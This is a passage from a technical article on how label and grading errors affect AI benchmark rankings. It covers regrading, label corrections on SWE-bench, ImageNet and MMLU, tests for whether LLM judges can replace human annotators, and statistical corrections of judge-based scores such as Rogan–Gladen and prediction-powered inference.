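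HAL's maintainers reproduced these faults and another that doubled some reported costs. They added warnings to the leaderboard about five weeks after Liu's report. The published scores had not changed by early November 2026.

Liu regraded saved conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with newer versions of the grading software. An announced fix for banking tasks reversed 4 of 136 pairwise rankings and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The maintainers had also revised the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Regrading with the revised criteria changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

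Regrading can also introduce new errors. The regrading program misread the format of four older telecom files and ran them without the customer's tools. This cut their scores by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed the new scores as usual. Rankings that combine old and new verdicts may therefore reflect differences in grading as much as differences between agents.

### Lower error rates

Correcting test labels did little to change the ranking of image classifiers in a 2021 study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average in ten widely used test sets, including 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On ImageNet, the network ResNet-50 stayed ahead of the smaller ResNet-18 after the corrections, but the order would have reversed if the share of mislabelled images had been about six percentage points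 higher.

A benchmark with a low average error rate can still have many errors in one area. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in which 14 experts found faults in about 6.5% of questions overall but 57% of those in one subject. A ranking based on the whole test could still hold despite these faults, but a ranking based on that subject alone would be very unreliable.

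BigO(Bench) tests whether models can identify how a program's running time and memory use grow with the size of its input. Its labels come from software that runs each program on increasingly large inputs, and their error rate is fairly high: in a sample, they matched human labels 84% of the time for running time and 82% for memory. Chambon and colleagues tested how label errors affect model comparisons by corrupting labels at a rate well above the random error they had measured.

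If the corruption is random, such an experiment tests robustness only to non-differential error. The software's real mistakes may favour some models over others. For example, the software can miss slow behaviour that only unusual inputs trigger. A model that correctly predicts the slow behaviour would then lose a point that a model that also misses it would get.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 18 systems on choosing an agent's next action, mostly with labels that programs had computed from simulated environments. An audit found that 98 of about 59,000 test records either had conflicting labels or also appeared in the development set. Removing them changed no system's score on any group of tasks by more than 3.5 points, which is unsurprising given how few records were removed. The ranking could still have changed, since two of the leading systems differed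 by only 0.2 points overall.

A second check in the same paper found a more important problem, which was that some actions marked wrong were as good as the labelled action. The researchers worked out the full consequences of every action marked wrong in three simulators. Between 5% and 42% of a fast system's errors were as good as the labelled action, depending on the system and the simulator. The share was higher for GPT-6.1, the strongest system. Among the errors it made after answering every factual question about the situation correctly, 34% were equally good in one simulator, 64% in another and 96% in the third. GPT-6.1 still ranked first overall, so the labels understated its lead but did not change which system won.

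The labels may have lowered GPT-6.1's rank on tasks from τ²-bench, where it came last among the six strongest systems despite being the best of them on nearly everything else. The labelled actions came from successful recorded conversations. GPT-6.1 often wrote to the customer again or repeated a lookup before making a change that the customer had just confirmed, and these extra steps accounted for 80% of its errors on those tasks. A cautious company might prefer the extra steps, but they are always scored as errors under these labels.

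### Label error and sampling noise

Two systems that swap places after a label correction may have been too close to rank with either set of labels, so the swap alone doesn't show that the old ranking was wrong.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real software issues. Its labels come from software tests that people wrote, some of which let faulty fixes through. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) used verdicts from a stricter set of tests to recheck the passing fixes of the top 30 agents in September 2026. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes, and between 10.8% and 23.2% across all 30 agents.

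Those rates differ between agents by more than chance would explain, so some of the error is differential. Before the correction, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, but afterwards only five were. The other 18 were nearly all tied with one another.

The correction also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents that had not been tied. But when Dong, Zhan and Hu deleted the same share of passes at random, about eight pairs reversed (95% range 4 to 11). The reversals are therefore no evidence that the stricter tests found the true order of neighbours. Neighbouring agents were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, and almost any change of that size would have reordered them.

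The stricter tests did not re-examine fixes that had failed, so the correction covers only fixes that were wrongly passed. In simulations where every agent had the same rate of wrongly failed fixes, these errors didn't make any neighbouring pair of agents distinguishable either.

The stricter tests also suggest that some passing fixes Li's coding judges rejected were faulty, although the two studies cover different sets of agents.

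Many of these rankings would be uncertain even if every label were correct. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified, giving each of the benchmark's 12 software projects equal weight. In 39 pairs, either the 95% interval for the difference in score included zero or the difference was under two points. Five pairs had a clear winner, and the result for the remaining pair depended on how much weight each project got. In one typical pair, the submissions had solved 396 and 394 of the 500 issues.

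Even the five clear results are doubtful. With 45 comparisons, a few can look significant by chance, and when Huang widened the intervals to allow for this, no pair had a clear winner. Dong, Zhan and Hu found the same for a later top ten. Their method would usually detect a difference of about six points, but all ten agents were within 3.6 points of each other.

When a benchmark can't distinguish between models, more informative labels sometimes help, though more accurate ones can't do much. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns a higher score. By contest score, the top ten models fall into three distinguishable groups. When Dong, Zhan and Hu replaced the scores with a pass for matching the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became one group. The pass labels were all correct, but they omitted the differences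 in score that had separated the models.

### Which rankings moved

Most of these corrections can be compared by counting the pairs that switched order in the rankings. The SWE-bench figure is an estimate based on the Kendall's tau of 0.51 between the old and new rankings.

| Benchmark | Source of the original error | Pairs of systems reversed |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, 4 agents | Grading program | 2 of 6 |
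| SWE-bench Verified, top 30 agents | Tests written by people | About a quarter |
| HAL airline tasks, 27 runs | Grading program | 48 of 351 (14%) |
| τ²-bench banking tasks, 17 submissions | Grading program | 4 of 136 (3%) |

Many of the reversals involved systems whose original scores were close, including all the neighbouring systems that switched places on SWE-bench and the original top two on τ-bench. In such cases, the old order was little evidence that one system was better than the other. The same is true of the new order unless the interval for the difference between the new scores excludes zero.

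Wider gaps closed or reversed when the labeling errors mainly affected one of the systems being compared. HAL's 13-point gap disappeared because the grader had skipped half of one scaffold's conversations and almost none of the other's. On BIRD, the same set of corrections raised one agent's score by 19 points and lowered another's by four. An evaluator could not have detected this imbalance from the overall error rate or the fall in the average score, and has to compare the errors system by system.

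## Using a small set of expert labels to test and correct model labels

An evaluator can't tell from a model judge's verdicts alone how often they are wrong, or which systems the errors favour. A hundred or so expert labels can help the evaluator decide whether the judge is good enough to replace human annotators, and correct the success rate calculated from its verdicts. Applying the same correction to a new system is much riskier, because the judge's error rates may change with the system.

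### Deciding whether a model can replace an annotator

There is no agreed value of kappa or F1 above which a model is good enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compare the model with each human annotator. The model and at least three people label 50 to 100 items. The evaluator then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees more closely with the remaining people.

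Suppose experts A, B and C and a model judge each mark 100 agent runs as successes or failures. On each run, the evaluator compares how well A and the judge match B and C. They tie on 75 runs, either because A and the judge gave the same verdict or because B and C disagreed with each other. B and C both agree with the judge on 10 of the other runs and with A on 15. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as A on 85% of runs, and A does at least as well as the judge on 90%.

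The judge is five points behind but far cheaper, so the test includes a cost allowance. Calderon and colleagues set this at 0.2 (20 points) when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge beats A if a paired t-test shows that its deficit is significantly smaller than the allowance. The standard error here is about five points, so the deficit is three standard errors below the 20-point allowance and the judge beats A. With a 10-point allowance, the deficit would be only one standard error below, which would not be enough. The evaluator repeats the comparison for B and C, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators.

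The allowance therefore has a large effect on the result, because a judge that trailed every expert by about ten points on these 100 runs would still pass.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten data sets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two small open models. The table shows the number of passes when the prompt contained no worked examples. The open models couldn't process images, so they were not tested on two of the data sets.

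| Human annotators | Material | Cost allowance | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Emotional support for queer teenagers, chatbot answers, summaries | 0.2 | 2 of 18 |
| Skilled annotators | Climate articles, prompts, skin lesions | 0.15 | 9 of 16 |
| Crowd workers | Word pairs, restaurant reviews (two sets), abstract pictures | 0.1 | 14 of 22 |

The models did worst when compared with experts, even though the allowance was largest there. The tasks differed too, so expertise may not be the only reason. At least one model passed the test on eight of the ten data sets. On a ninth, the summaries, at least one passed once the prompt included four labelled examples. No model passed on the tenth, the chatbot answers from MT-Bench.

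Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is worse than the annotators. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time and pairs of experts matched each other 66% of the time, yet GPT-4o didn't beat any of the experts in the test. There were only 120 items, with about two expert labels each, so leaving out one expert usually left a single label to compare with. When the remaining annotators are few or inconsistent, it is hard to show with this test that either the model or the excluded annotator is better.

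A model can also pass on one kind of judgement and still be weak on another. On the skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An evaluator who needs several kinds of judgement should test each one separately.

For comparing AI systems, a more serious limitation is that the test combines items from all the systems. A judge could pass overall while being too lenient with one agent and too strict with another. The test also rewards agreement with the experts' consensus, so a judge that shares their mistakes is not penalized for them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) addresses a related problem with models that check test items, here pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. The paper measures whether a model catches the pairs whose labels people reject, rather than overall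 agreement, because a model that approved everything would agree with people on every good pair.

### When annotators label different items

The alternative annotator test needs a few people who each label many items. In crowdsourcing, many people often label only a few items each, and experts may do the same when the items are long documents. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test for these cases. Of its 20 data sets, 11 did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests.

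Their version needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them. A program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, takes three human labels for each and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two annotators. The program then replaces one human label per item with the model's and calculates alpha again. It repeats the whole process many times with new samples.

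By default, the test allows the model to increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha can fall by up to 0.04, to 0.56. The model passes if alpha falls by no more than the allowed amount in at least 95% of the samples.

Omar and colleagues prove that, as the number of items grows, the chance that the new test passes a model that exceeds the allowance falls to 5% or less. In their simulations, about 100 items were often enough. The new test also made more correct decisions than the alternative annotator test in simulations where the same people had labelled every item.

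With real data, 18 models passed 71 of 201 tests (35%) when they reasoned step by step, and 95 (47%) when each model used whichever of five prompting methods worked best. The higher figure is probably too high if the same items were used to choose the prompt and test the model. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then little shared judgement for a model to preserve.

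Even the minimum of three labels on each of 100 items requires 300 expert judgements. Each lawyer's judgement in JudgmentBench cost roughly $16, and at that rate 300 would cost about $4,800.

### Correcting a judge's score

A judge that isn't good enough to replace an expert can still be useful if expert labels correct its average. One method is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the judge passes a share q of the runs, the estimated true success rate p is

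p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates on the runs that experts labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by writing the judged rate in terms of the true rate, as in the formula given earlier, and solving for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval, along with a way of dividing up the expert labels that makes the interval narrower.

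Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the model judge's average over all the runs and adds the average difference between the expert and judge labels (expert minus judge) on the runs that experts audited. Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 runs. Experts audit 100 of these, chosen at random, and pass 50%, while the judge passes 58% of the same 100. The judge's pass rate was eight points too high on the audited runs, so the estimated pass rate for all 1,000 runs is 60 − 8 = 52%.

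The Rogan–Gladen formula needs more detail from the audit, namely the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose the judge passed 45 of the 50 real successes and 13 of the 50 failures, so these rates are 0.90 and 0.26. With the judge's overall pass rate of 0.60, the estimated true success rate is (0.60 − 0.26) / (0.90 − 0.26), or about 53%.

The judge's pass rate was two percentage points higher on the full set than on the audited sample, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few successes. The two methods are similar in that each starts from the experts' 50% and adds some multiple, λ, of those two points.

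| Method | λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 50.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.66 | 51.3% |
| PPI | 1 | 52.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J = 1.56 | 53.1% |

PPI++ is a version of PPI that chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that when the judge is weak and J approaches zero, λ in PPI++ also approaches zero, so the estimate approaches the one given by the expert labels alone. In the Rogan–Gladen formula, λ instead grows without limit, so a small sampling error can change the estimate greatly.

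The corrected estimate is much more trustworthy than the judge's 60%, but it is not very precise. PPI's 95% interval runs from about 44% to 60%, compared with 40% to 60% using the expert labels alone.

### How many labels a judge can save

How much a judge adds to the expert labels depends on ρ, the correlation between its labels and the experts'. If judged runs are plentiful and the evaluator uses the best λ, the estimate is as precise as one from 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many expert labels without a judge. In the example ρ is 0.65, so the 100 audited runs give the same precision as about 170 without a judge. A judge needs a correlation of about 0.71 to match the precision of twice as many expert labels. If half the runs succeed and the judge errs equally often in both directions, that means agreeing with the experts on about 85% of runs.

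Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of expert labels needed to estimate that model's score with a given precision. The result assumes that the expert labels are correct and cover a random sample, and it allows any number of labels from the judge. For verdicts of success or failure, "no more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers.

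Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and so is the judge. The most informative judge with that accuracy never passes a wrong answer but rejects a quarter of the right ones. Its ρ² is 0.375, so each expert label is worth 1.6 expert labels used without the judge. Under these conditions, the limit for a judge that is better than chance is twice the model's success rate, so it is close to two only when the model is nearly always right.

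The condition is reasonable for questions with two options. A judge that works out its own answer grades the model correctly exactly when that answer is right, so its accuracy as a judge equals its accuracy on the test. The condition is less reasonable for tasks where checking is easier than solving. In the worked example, the judge assessed 82% of runs correctly while the agent succeeded on 50%, so the limit doesn't apply. The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

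Dorner and colleagues found that the savings were even smaller in practice. Li calculated the value of each label for the judges in three sets of agent runs, for estimating both one agent's success rate and the difference between two agents on the same tasks.

| Data | One agent's success rate | Difference between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| τ-bench, airline | 1.30 | 1.04 |
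| τ-bench, retail | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.13 | 1.08 |

A model judge saves fewer expert labels when comparing two agents than when scoring one, because two agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. On SWE-bench, their results had a correlation of 0.62. Only the tasks where one agent succeeds and the other fails show which is better, so the judge has to label those correctly.

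### Reusing a correction on a new system

Having experts label a sample for every new version of a system is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. The Rogan–Gladen formula seems to allow this because q is its only system-specific term. PPI, however, needs expert labels for the system being scored. Fiedler shows that adapting PPI to share one sample between systems turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

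When the judge's error rates differ between versions, its score for the new version shifts by an amount d, the differential error defined earlier. Correcting the new score with the old error rates removes the shrinkage, but it leaves d in place and divides it by the old J:

error in the new version's corrected score = d / J(old)

In the earlier example, an agent's true success rate rose from 50% to 55% while the judge's false-positive rate fell from 0.2 to 0.1. J was 0.7 for the old version, and d was −4.5 points. The judge passes 54% of the new version's runs, and correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.54 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 48.6%. That is 6.4 points below the true rate, which is 4.5 divided by 0.7. The corrected scores therefore show a loss of 1.4 points instead of the real gain of 5, slightly worse than the 1-point loss in the uncorrected scores. If J had been 0.25, the same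 d would have made the corrected score 18 points too low.

Li's coding judges had J values nearer that lower figure, with medians between 0.19 and 0.38 across the 20 pairs of old and new versions. Correcting the new version's score with the old error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and increased the error in 59 of 60 cases. In 35% of cases the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%, so Li had to set it to the nearer limit.

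Some of this was noise, because dividing by a small J also enlarges sampling error. In Li's simulations of a judge with no differential error, the correction multiplied the average error in comparisons by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. Before the correction, the real judges' shrinkage and differential error had also partly cancelled each other out. The correction removed the shrinkage and enlarged the differential error.

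The correction increased error less elsewhere. On the runs that all four judges had completed, it raised Claude Opus 5.5's average error from 3.5 to 5.2 points. On AgentRewardBench, it raised the average error across the judges from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

Fiedler found a failure in a comparison of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

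| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong model ahead by more than twice as much as the uncorrected labels did, and its interval still excluded zero. Only PPI++ clearly put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead. It overstated the lead by a similar amount with another judge, so Gemma may simply have done unusually well on the labelled questions.

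Comparing J between the two models would have shown a clear problem in biology, but this check can miss one. In maths, the difference in J was small enough to be chance. The shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind (95% interval 3.0 to 15.6), although the models were almost tied.

A more detailed correction might help if the judge's errors depend on the kind of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that can use separate error rates for different groups of outputs. If a judge makes more errors on long runs whichever agent produced them, separate rates for short and long runs could remove much of the differential error. But in Li's coding data, the mix of tasks could explain an average of only 3.5 points of the error per comparison, while an average of 6.4 points was specific to the agents.

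### Why calibration helped in another study

Huang seems to have found the opposite on AgentRewardBench, one of the data sets Li used. Huang used runs from three of the four agents to fit a model that predicted the expert's label from an automatic label and the task's benchmark, then applied it to the fourth agent. The predictions were better than the automatic labels for all four agents, whether those labels came from GPT-4o mini or the official rules.

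The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Huang used the Brier loss, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. An automatic label in effect predicts success with a probability of 0 or 1, so each mistake has a loss of 1. In the AgentRewardBench test set, the expert judged about 61% of the runs that GPT-4o mini labeled successes to be successful, and about 6% of those it labeled failures. Replacing its success labels with 0.61 and its failure labels with 0.06 would lower the Brier loss from 0.18 to 0.12 solely by expressing uncertainty. That reduction is close to the average improvement of 0.052 that Huang reports for this judge.

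This kind of calibration does little to show which agent is better. On any one benchmark, it gives a pass nearly the same probability whichever agent earned it, so the agent with more passes usually stays ahead. With these figures, it also shrinks the gap between agents to a little over half the size measured from the judge's labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula enlarges the gap to undo the shrinkage caused by the judge's errors, but it also enlarges any differential error. The same labels can therefore predict individual runs better after calibration, yet be a worse guide to which agent to release after the Rogan–Gladen correction. Huang also cautions that the results cover only these four agents and tasks, and that new models would need a separate test.

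### Auditing both versions

A safer way to compare two versions is a paired audit, in which the evaluator draws tasks at random and gets reference labels for both versions on each task. Li simulated such audits using the SWE-bench test results as the reference labels. With 80 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions averaged 14.9 points wide with the reference labels alone. Adding the judge's labels through PPI++ narrowed it by about 5%, to 14.2 points. Ordinary PPI widened it to 19.8 points because it sets λ to 1, which was too high for such a weak judge. On AgentRewardBench, where the judges were better, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%.

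Nearly all the benefit came from the reference labels. The PPI++ intervals from 80 tasks contained the true difference about 94% of the time on both data sets, while intervals based only on the judge contained it 80% of the time on SWE-bench and 77% on AgentRewardBench. An interval of about seven points either side would be narrow enough to reveal a serious decline but too wide to show which of two similar versions is better, and half of Li's version pairs differed by less than five points.

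Evaluations need fewer expert labels if experts can skip uninformative cases. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a method that uses labels only where the old and new versions give different outputs, since identical outputs can't contribute to a difference. A judge can help choose which of these cases to label, as long as every case has some minimum chance of selection and is chosen before its label is known. A bad judge then wastes labels but doesn't make the conclusion invalid. The method should suit classifiers better than agents, whose runs are rarely identical.

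Li tried a looser form of this method for agents, allocating more labels to tasks where the judge's verdicts on the two versions differed. On SWE-bench, the interval was 15.0 points wide, no better than using randomly chosen reference labels without the judge.

### What to sample and report

An evaluator who wants to correct a system's score should choose runs for experts to label at random from that system's runs. Runs chosen because they are convenient or memorable may be easier to judge than the rest, which would bias the corrected score. Comparing two systems requires expert labels for both, preferably on the same tasks. The evaluator can sample more of the runs that matter more or are harder to judge, but must then weight the results to match the proportions in the full set.

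Disagreement between models can help find hard cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that divided the models. A single expert's label is much less reliable for such cases, so getting a second is a sensible use of a limited budget. The audit should also include cases where the models agree, since they can agree on a wrong answer.

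A sample that is good for assessing a judge may be unsuitable for correcting its scores. Unell and colleagues draw 20 random subsets of items and measure how closely the judge's scores agree with those of other models on each. They send experts the subset whose level of agreement is closest to that of the full set. The resulting estimates of the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores had 18.7% less error on average than those from a single random sample, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels. But Unell and colleagues accept some bias to reduce the typical error, and the usual PPI interval assumes random sampling.

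Fiedler recommends first stating whether a score is the judge's raw output or a corrected estimate. If it is corrected, the report should give the method, the number of expert labels and the system they came from. It should also give the judge's two error rates and J, with confidence intervals. A comparison should include these for each system, along with the difference in J and its interval. The report should explain which sources of uncertainty the score's interval covers, because an interval that ignores the limited number of expert labels will be too narrow. If J is low or differs clearly between the systems, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.
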